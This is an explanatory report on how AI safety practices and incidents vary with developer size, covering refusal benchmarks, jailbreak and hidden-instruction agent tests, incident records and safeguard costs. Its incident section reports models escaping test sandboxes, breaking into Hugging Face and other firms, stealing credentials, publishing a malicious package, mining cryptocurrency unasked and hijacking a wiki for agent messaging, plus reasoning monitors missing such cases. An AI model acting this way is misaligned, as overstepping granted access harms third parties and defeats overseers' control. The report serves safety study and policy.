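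*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) recommends that businesses add protections around the open-weight models they use. These protections can make misuse by a business's own customers or staff harder, but they don't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

Because refusals are so easy to remove, a developer that plans to publish a model needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI tested for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The resulting model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below the company's "High" threshold for biological risk. DeepSeek's new policy requires tests without the filters that run on its servers, but these tests can still underestimate the danger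 if they leave the model's refusals in place.

The amount of harm also depends on how helpful a model is once it stops refusing. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested 14 models on fraud and cybercrime and found that text-based models gave criminals little practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed more risk than closed models with safeguards.

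Open-weight models are catching up with closed models on cyber tasks. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on these tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If it keeps shrinking, society will have less time to prepare for a new ability before it appears in a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

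Developers can try to make a model safe by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, so that attackers have less to extract. UK AISI tested this method on open-weight protein models and found in October that it was effective, but that further training might restore the missing knowledge. The method may therefore make misuse harder but not impossible.

Publishing weights also has safety benefits. UK AISI notes that open-weight models support research, let many more people look for faults, and reduce market concentration.

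### Separating size from openness

Comparing a developer's open and closed models holds the developer's size constant, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes such a comparison for OpenAI. Direct attempts to misuse GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, succeeded 70% of the time, and indirect attacks succeeded 32.8%. The model was substantially less safe than every closed model in the test, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

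OpenAI made both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2, so its budget and country can't explain the difference between them. The cause may be that OpenAI published only GPT-OSS-120B's weights, but that model is also several months older, and OpenAI may have protected GPT-5.2 with filters as well as better training. The comparison still shows that a model from a rich American frontier lab isn't necessarily well protected.

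Comparing open-weight models with each other is a fairer test of the effect of a developer's size, because none of them benefits from a hosted service. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American start-up Reflection AI tested its own Beam model and 12 other open-weight models on BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 biology requests. A model should refuse the 398 dangerous requests and answer the 144 harmless ones.

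| Model | Developer | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 77.1% |
| Beam | Reflection AI | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 61.3% |
| The other ten, including Nemotron 3 Ultra, Qwen 3.8 Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | Nvidia, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and others | 35.9% or less |

Reflection's model refused more of the dangerous requests than OpenAI's, and far more than the models from Nvidia and Alibaba, both enormous companies. Size evidently doesn't determine how well a developer trains its models to refuse. Country doesn't fully explain the results either, because Nvidia is American and its model was in the bottom group. GPT-OSS-120B, which looked weak beside closed models, was among the best in this comparison.

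Beam refuses much more often than the other models, and differences in biological knowledge don't seem to explain this. On a separate test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, GLM-5.2 60.7% and Kimi K3 60%, all far above the 31% reference score for human experts. Beam still answered 97.2% of the harmless requests, slightly fewer than the other models did.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Reflection ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in doing well. Three AI models were used to classify each answer as a refusal or not, and all three were versions of models in the comparison. The test also used single, plain requests, so it doesn't show how well Beam's refusals would hold up against jailbreaks or changes to the weights. Reflection is small only compared with companies like Nvidia. It used about 10,500 advanced chips for Beam's reinforcement learning,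 so a university group might not be able to repeat what it did.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on how the size of the model itself relates to safety. It tested eight open-weight models with 264 requests, first plainly and then with 11 kinds of jailbreak. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. For the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, the increase was about 21 percentage points. This implies that the average for the five larger models hardly changed.

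This could matter for small developers, who often choose small models because they are cheap to run. But a large company can publish a small model, and two people can fine-tune a large one, so the result doesn't measure the effect of a developer's resources. Maple and colleagues call the result tentative because they tested few models. They also report that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and that some models may have refused the jailbreaks because of suspicious wording rather than the harmful content.

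Refusal rates are only a rough guide to how much a model would help someone. Reflection also ran a small uplift trial, which none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had done for the flagship model assessed there. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

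Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Twenty people are too few to establish that, especially since one did much better than the rest, and the trial had no comparison group working without an AI model. The trial does suggest that most novices would fail with either model, even though one model refuses much more often than the other. The exceptional participant's result still matters, because a biological attack might need only one person to succeed.

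## What do the records of incidents show?

Incident records describe harm that has already happened, which safety tests can only predict. But an incident gets into the records only if somebody notices it and makes it public, and developers differ greatly in how hard they look and how much they reveal. The records are therefore good evidence of how particular safeguards failed, but they don't reliably show which developers are safest.

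### Models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a typical test, a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic and OpenAI run these tests without their usual protections against cyberattacks.

| Developer | When the models broke in | Who found out first | When the public learned |
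|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July |
| Anthropic | January, and April or later | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | 30 July for three cases, September for a fourth |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| Google | May | Someone outside Google, which heard at the end of July | September |

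OpenAI's case was the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then spent several days inside Hugging Face's systems looking for answers to their test. They obtained some private data and a large number of login credentials.

OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen models getting onto the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the cybersecurity tests soon resumed. This kind of failure is more likely in a big organisation. In a lab of ten people, whoever saw the problem in May would probably have helped deal with the one in July.

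After the attack, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, for an independent analysis. Their analysis ran to 91 pages, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the missed warning in May.

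Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs for similar cases, which began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, found three intrusions by the second, and notified the victims three days after that. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything. The earliest intrusion dated from April, so it's possible that nobody would have found the intrusions without OpenAI's disclosure.

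In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

In August, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth intrusion, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

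Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had mostly blamed a mistake in the test environment, which left the machines connected to the internet although Claude had been told they were not. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had dismissed strong evidence that their targets were real and were willing to cause harm to finish the task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's quick disclosure was useful to other labs, but its first account understated its models' fault.

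The later models seem better, though not reliably. In a simulation of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now includes tests like this in its pre-release checks. Its new live monitors reliably detect the behaviour, but another new monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. OpenAI is also relying more on monitoring its models' written reasoning, which Fortune (2026) warns does not always accurately reflect a model's goals.

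### One testing company, three developers

Google and Meta disclosed much less. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini got into three companies' servers in May but apparently took no information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) adds that Google did not think the intrusions required public disclosure. The public learned of them from *The Wall Street Journal*, roughly seven weeks after Google did.

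Disclosing the intrusions would have helped other developers that were checking their own tests that summer, even if Gemini hadn't taken anything. Google may have thought that disclosure was unnecessary in that case.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August in a statement that *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called very brief and vague. The Information ran *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* as an exclusive, which suggests that Meta was responding to reporters rather than announcing the case itself. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after its investigation.

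Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same outside company, Irregular, to run the tests. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic described its own case as a misunderstanding with Irregular and said either company could have caught it by checking the internet connection or watching the logs.

The three companies' cases are therefore not independent evidence that each was careless. They may largely reflect one supplier's set-up, which none of its customers checked well enough. OpenAI's case was different because its models got onto the internet on their own through a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

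Government testers can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that UK AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI model got onto the internet, this time during training. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

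OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It published a report within a week. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

OpenAI handled this case much better than the one in July. Its monitor detected the problem within 15 minutes, whereas in the summer senior staff took weeks to understand what earlier models were doing. But the network controls had failed again, which is worrying because OpenAI had every reason to check them after the Hugging Face attack two months earlier.

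OpenAI hasn't always disclosed incidents so quickly. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept quiet about a model that took over a wiki page so that AI agents could exchange messages. OpenAI was dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack at the time, and has since been working on rules for disclosing such cases.

### Chatbots and users' deaths

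The best-known harms to individual users involve chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or failed to get help for someone at risk. A young company and a frontier lab have both faced lawsuits over such cases.

The first case involved Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to fictional characters. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued the company that October. Character.AI responded with new safety features, including suicide-prevention pop-ups, and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Character.AI did not stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters until November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the start-up's technology and hired its founders,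 agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and denied responsibility for the boy's death in its reply to the court.

Character.AI and OpenAI each announced new protections within weeks of first being sued over a death, although OpenAI had ten months to learn from Character.AI's case. OpenAI's greater resources do not seem to have prevented the same kind of failure. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm content, yet the conversations continued. If so, the company was already monitoring for self-harm but lacked an adequate procedure for acting on what it found.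 A small company with a much cheaper filter could have the same problem.

### Exposed data and sexual images

Some failures can happen without advanced AI. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch. Wiz disclosed the problem publicly, and one of its founders thought others had probably found the database too, because it was so easy to find.

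DeepSeek was already training some of the world's best open-weight models, so it had skilled engineers. But it had also become famous within weeks, and its security may not have kept up. Large companies expose data too. For example, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

A similar mistake revealed how people were using GenNomis, an image generator from a small South Korean company. In March 2025, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding an unprotected database of more than 95,000 files. Many were sexually explicit, and some appeared to show children. The company closed the database without replying to him, and its website later went offline. If the database had been secure, outsiders might never have learned what the service was producing or recorded an incident.

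xAI is a good test of whether wealth brings more care. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the images showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

The failure was obvious, since people had been misusing image generators in this way for years. Victims and journalists raised the alarm. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, but the misuse continued. About a week later, the company announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission both opened investigations that month.

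xAI also announced that it had raised $20 billion that month, so it could certainly have afforded a filter and staff to test it. One company can't show how wealth affects developers in general, but xAI's case does show that money doesn't guarantee even basic precautions. Its size also made the harm worse. GenNomis had to attract its own users, while Grok was built into a social network with hundreds of millions of them.

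### Why counting incidents is misleading

Two public databases try to collect AI incidents from every kind of developer. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database from published reports, and readers can search it by the developer allegedly involved. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. Counting incidents by developer in either database would mostly measure how often the press writes about each company.

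Two OECD entries, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), appear to describe the same event, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. The first summary reports no damage, but the second says that the model altered another company's systems.

The monitor also counts some events in which nobody was harmed. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) records that a researcher found a way to feed Gemini hidden instructions. The monitor classified this as an incident because the flaw could harm users. But Gemini's three real intrusions in May 2026 could not appear in any database built on public reports until September.

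Internal testing inflates the figures for frontier labs even more. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. These included failed attempts to get round restrictions, and tests in which a company tried to make its own model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the company.

A lab can record far more incidents than another because it runs more tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in tests that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a lab that did 200,000 runs would record 3,000 attempts, and a lab that did 200 would record three.

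Small developers are less likely to see rare failures because they run fewer tests. Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A developer running 1,000 similar tests, with the same chance of failure in each, would have only about a 4% chance of seeing one, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that its models don't fail this way.

For harm to the public, the number of users is a better starting point than the number of tests. Suppose a large lab has a billion users and 50 recorded incidents, while a small developer has a million users and one recorded incident:

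| | Large lab | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 1 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 0.05 | 1 |
| Share of incidents that become public | 50% | 10% |
| Estimated actual incidents | 100 | 10 |
| Estimated incidents per million users | 0.1 | 10 |

The large lab has 50 times as many recorded incidents, but the small developer's recorded rate is 20 times higher. After adjusting for incidents that never become public, the small developer's rate is 100 times higher. The formula is

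actual rate = recorded incidents ÷ (share that becomes public × number of users)

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. The share is probably higher for large labs, because journalists follow them closely, the labs search their own records, and some laws now require them to report serious incidents. But a large company can also keep an incident quiet, as Google did for seven weeks.

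The small developer could also have no recorded incidents by chance. Even if every incident became public, its actual rate could be as high as three per million users, which is 60 times the large lab's recorded rate. At that rate, the expected total would be three incidents, and there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. A short clean record therefore can't show that a small developer is safer.

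The number of people using an open-weight model is hard even to estimate. One download may serve a single person or a company with a million customers, and the developer usually cannot tell which. If someone uses an altered copy to help commit fraud, the victim may never find out which model was involved.

### Which harms depend on size?

Exposed databases, sexual images and harm to vulnerable users have occurred at both large and much smaller companies. These incidents depend less on how capable a model is than on who can use it and whether the developer took ordinary precautions. A small developer therefore can't assume its models are too weak to cause these harms.

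So far, the only known intrusions into outside systems during tests occurred at the three leading frontier labs, at Meta, and in UK AISI's tests of an Anthropic model. Meta's models trail the frontier, so these intrusions are not limited to the leading labs, but none is yet known at a company short of money.

This may partly reflect who has looked for incidents. Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed until it searched its records, and a smaller developer might not keep such records or have anyone to search them. Some near-frontier models also have much of the necessary ability. Kimi K3, for example, completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. ROME, a much smaller agent, has already exceeded its intended limits. Alibaba researchers reported that during training it opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, without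 being asked to do either.

In the most elaborate behaviour, many agents at OpenAI shared discoveries and divided up the work of an attack. This required a very capable model and an enormous amount of computing, and there is no known equivalent at a small developer. But Claude got into its victims' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and OpenAI expects open-weight models to match the abilities its own agents used soon. Once they do, a small team could cause a similar incident just by leaving an agent running on a difficult task with an open internet connection.

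## Which safeguards can a small developer afford?

Some safeguards cost about the same for every developer, so they take a much larger share of a small developer's budget. Others cost more as the training run or the number of users grows, so a small developer pays less for them. Whether a small developer can afford a safeguard depends largely on which kind it is and on whether someone else has already paid for the expensive part.

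### A simple cost model

A developer's yearly spending on safeguards is roughly

cost = F + (t × T) + (u × U)

where F is the fixed cost, T is what the developer spends on training, t is the fraction that safeguards add to it, U is the number of requests from users, and u is the cost of protecting each request.

In the table's illustrative example, each developer spends 60% of its budget on training, and it costs $1 to protect 1,000 requests.

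| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $5 million | $500 million |
| Fixed cost | $300,000 (6%) | $300,000 (0.06%) |
| 1% added to training | $30,000 (0.6%) | $3 million (0.6%) |
| Protecting requests | $20,000 for 20 million (0.4%) | $2 million for 2 billion (0.4%) |
| Total | $350,000 (7%) | $5.3 million (1.06%) |

The large developer spends 15 times as much, but the small one spends nearly seven times as large a share of its budget. Almost all of the difference in share comes from the fixed cost. If free tools and templates cut that cost from $300,000 to $50,000, the small developer's total would fall to 2% of its budget.

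The cost model doesn't account for the greater number of products a large company has to test, which makes its fixed costs higher in practice. It also leaves out what happens to requests when a developer only publishes weights. The developer pays nothing to protect them, but perhaps nobody else protects them either.

### A model card, a contact and a plan

The cheapest safeguards need a few days of somebody's time and hardly any computing.

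Chae and colleagues offer a template for the safety section of a model card, to replace the general disclaimers that many developers rely on. Developers use it to report which models and synthetic data the new model came from, how they trained it to behave, and how it did in safety tests.

The first of these is especially useful for fine-tuned models. A model trained on another model's answers may have learned its habits of refusing or complying from them, and a user can't tell this from the weights. A team that kept notes could probably fill in the template in a day or two. The benefit is harder to measure, because a card prevents harm only if someone reads and acts on it.

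A reporting contact lets outsiders tell a developer about dangerous faults. Kale and colleagues report that some developers of both open and closed models already let users report harmful outputs, prompts or whole models. Hugging Face also gives models a public discussion page, such as the one for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. These pages are fine for ordinary bugs, but someone who has found a way to get weapons instructions out of a model shouldn't post it publicly. The developer also needs a private address and someone to read the reports sent there.

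Outside reports lead to fixes. DeepSeek closed its exposed database soon after Wiz reported it, and OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after hearing from SecureBio.

An incident plan can be two pages long. It should name the person who can take a service offline, a deputy, the records to keep, and the people to notify. For an open-weight model, it should also cover taking down the download page, warning known users, and asking hosting companies to switch versions.

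The plan also needs to cover reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Kale and colleagues explain that American law requires AI developers and providers to report such material and retain records, although they generally can't lawfully access it for their own purposes. An employee who forwards a suspect image to colleagues for a second opinion could make the situation much worse.

Nobody has a good measurement of how much harm a written plan prevents, but OpenAI's missed warning before the Hugging Face attack shows why a plan needs a clear rule for passing warnings on. A plan can fail in the same way if nobody has practised it, so a small team should spend an hour working through an invented case.

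### Public tests and free tools

Safety testing used to require developers to write their own software to question a model and score its answers. UK AISI removed much of that work in 2024 when it released Inspect, a free, open-source testing tool. The developer supplies tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a scoring rule. Inspect then runs the tests and keeps a log. A companion collection has ready-made versions of many public tests, including AgentHarm, which checks whether an AI agent will carry out harmful tasks.

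Running the tests can also be cheap. If a developer runs 16,458 questions, and each uses 3,000 tokens for the model's answer and another model's judgement of it, the total is about 49 million tokens, or roughly $250 at an assumed price of $5 per million. A model that reasons at length before answering might use ten times as many tokens, but most companies can still afford $2,500. The developer also has to pay someone to set up the tests and interpret the failures, which will usually cost more than the computing.

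Even one person can test a large model. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3 for honesty, resistance to jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and several other properties, and published the logs. The audit compared Moonshot's own service with a copy of the weights on another company's servers. Moonshot's service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, while the other service did neither, so a difference in results couldn't be attributed to the filter alone. When someone else has set up the services, a tester can easily credit one feature with a difference that another may have caused.

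Companies that fine-tune models have a particular reason to run such tests, because even training on harmless data can damage a model's protections. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models with circuit breaking, a protection that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and trained them further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The protection quickly stopped working. A firm that trains a model on its own invoices could unknowingly have the same problem. Running the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning would give it a good chance of finding out.

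One serious weakness of public tests is that a model can score well without the knowledge being tested. WMDP-Bio is a widely used multiple-choice test of biological knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They had to drop questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A small developer that ran the original test could easily conclude that its model knew much more than it did.

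Questions from public tests also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for traces of 20 public tests in four base models and argues that the problem has recently become much worse. The amount varies. For MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the probe matched 4.7% of the questions in one model and under 1% in the other three, and it rarely matched the answers as well. Leakage can do more harm in a safety test, because a model can pass by learning to refuse only the published requests. A perfect score on a famous set of requests from 2023 therefore means very little. A developer can cheaply check whether the model also refuses unpublished requests by writing fifty new ones and keeping them private.

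### What K2-Horizon's tests found

The K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026, are an example of how much safety testing a university institute can do when most of its tasks come from datasets that anyone can use. The K2 Team is not small by academic standards, since its largest model has 375 billion parameters, and it has not published what the tests cost.

The chat tests consisted of 88 tasks from 65 datasets. Each task had up to 200 questions, for a total of 16,458 per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests and 0.918 for resisting jailbreaks.

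Comparing it with the team's previous model, K2-V2, is more informative. Both had the same overall average, 0.901, but for different reasons:

| Chat test | K2-Horizon | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests that look suspicious | 0.800 | 0.637 |

K2-V2 was harder to trick, but it also refused many more legitimate questions. Publishing only the average would have hidden this trade-off. K2-Horizon still refused about half of the most difficult harmless requests.

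The agent tests were far less reassuring. The K2 Team gave each model 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones, in which it could use a browser, files, code and other tools. The table shows the percentage of malicious tasks in which the model provided no usable help, followed by the percentage of harmless tasks it completed.

| Agent test | K2-Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
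| Openly malicious requests (194) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Malicious instructions hidden in content (40) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All malicious tasks (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57) | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon completely refused only one of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions. A team that had run only the chat tests would have seen a refusal score of 0.976 and might have thought the model was ready to work unattended. The *K2-Horizon* report concludes that the model recognises danger mainly from explicit wording, and fails when the harm comes from an action such as deleting files. CAISI found something similar in GLM-5.2, which refused openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop exploits.

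CAISI found that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, but hidden instructions in the K2 Team's tests led the model to give usable help or take a harmful action in 45% of cases. The K2 Team used only 40 tasks, which differed from CAISI's, but a business still shouldn't rely on either result alone.

Even the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 0.873 for refusing plainly harmful chat requests. But in agent tests involving malicious code, the largest model withheld usable help in only 23.1% of tasks, compared with 30.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A developer therefore can't expect to fix an unsafe agent by making the model bigger. The K2 Team thinks the agents' unsafe behavior comes from how it trained all six models. If so, one change to the training could improve the whole family.

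Agent tests need more engineering than chat tests. The K2 Team ran each task in a fresh, disposable environment and blocked all internet traffic except the connection to the model. This is worth copying because Claude broke into real companies partly because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet.

The scores are probably somewhat optimistic because each model attempted each task only once, and no attacker adjusted the attack after seeing the model's response. The suite also has the gap in biological and chemical weapons testing acknowledged in K2-Horizon's documentation. Free tools make existing tests cheap to run, but developers still need experts to create the missing ones.

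### Filter models

A filter model reads a user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and decides whether they break the rules. Developers can download several for free, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can write their own rules for gpt-oss-safeguard in plain language.

The cost of running a filter rises with use, but it can be low. K2-Horizon's largest model uses about 23.6 billion parameters for each token. A 1-billion-parameter filter that processed all inputs and outputs would add roughly 4% to the computation, and an 8-billion-parameter filter would add about a third. A small company might reasonably run the smaller filter on everything and send only doubtful cases to the larger one.

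Reviewing a safety filter's mistakes can cost more than running the filter. Meta reported that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless answers in its own English-language test. On a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day, that rate would produce 4,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 133 hours a day. Everyday requests are mostly easier to judge than test questions, so the real rate should be lower, but even at 1%, review would take 33 hours a day. A small host will have to let the filter block most flagged requests automatically and keep human review for the worst categories and for complaints.

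Filters can make a huge difference when the main model has weak refusals, as they did for the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. However, those were OpenAI's own filters. A free general-purpose filter may do much worse on a specialised subject like this, and worse in languages its developer didn't test.

A filter protects a downloaded model only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. Kale and colleagues point out that even the safety classifiers supplied with some open image models are vulnerable. A developer that publishes weights can still recommend a filter and include working code for it, which helps honest businesses that would otherwise not get round to adding one.

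### Matching images against known abuse material

Developers of image and video models often collect training pictures from the internet, and some of those collections have contained CSAM. A developer can look for known examples without viewing them by calculating a hash, or short digital fingerprint, for each training image and comparing it with a list of hashes from an organisation such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

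The lists aren't public, but Kale and colleagues explain that AI developers may use them for matching and reporting. Their definition of a developer includes individuals, so small size alone doesn't rule anyone out, though arranging access takes some effort. The calculations are simple compared with training an image model, and the people running the check don't have to look through the pictures.

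A small organisation can do this even with a very large dataset. LAION, a German nonprofit, withdrew its collection of more than five billion image links after Stanford researchers found abuse material there in December 2023. It then worked with child-protection organisations to check the collection against their lists, and released a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 suspect links removed.

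Hashes only find images that someone has already identified. To catch new ones, a developer can add a classifier trained to recognise abuse and exclude websites known to host it, but neither will catch everything. Removing every such image might still not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Kale and colleagues trained a model on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none showing both, and it could still generate blonde people wearing glasses. A model that has learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children could combine those too.

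Some developers therefore remove adult sexual material as well. This seems sensible for a general-purpose image model, although nobody knows how much they have to remove. Kale and colleagues cite an experiment that used glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity. After researchers removed 94% of the pictures of children, the model could still produce children wearing glasses. Hash matching is still worth doing because it keeps known victims' images out of the training data.

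### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can also leave dangerous text out of the training data so that a model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, is the best public test of whether this works for language models.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data in two steps:

1. A keyword search looked for terms related to biological threats. A document with fewer than two of them passed without further checks, as more than 91% of the main training documents did.
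2. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which ones to exclude.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the second step and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, about 8.4% of the main training documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio in which the model couldn't see the answer options together, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They also resisted regaining the knowledge when researchers trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with the best protections added after training.

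That is a large improvement, but the attack was still cheap. It took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. Earlier protections usually fail within a few hundred steps, which would cost about $4 at the same rate. The filtering could therefore stop a casual attacker, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would stop a group that spent $100,000.

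Filtering added an estimated 18% to the chip-hours needed to train one of the models, and developers pay for rented chips by the hour. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, and would cost around $8,600 at $3 an hour. Training one of the models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or some 16,000 chip-hours if each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second. The claim that filtering costs less than 1% is based on the number of operations in the second step, which was 0.83% of the number used to train the model.

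A developer could probably spend less than $8,600 on filtering. The keyword search doesn't need expensive AI chips, and one filtered dataset can serve several models. O'Brien and colleagues also released their data and code, so the next team can skip much of the work. Even the full amount is modest for anyone who can afford to train a model like this.

However, filtering takes a larger share of compute for smaller models, whereas the cost model uses 1% for every developer. The compute needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute needed for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. If filtering takes 0.83% of the operations for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it would take about 6% for one with 0.9 billion and under 0.1% for one with 70 billion. The smallest models, for which the share is largest, are also the least likely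 to be dangerous.

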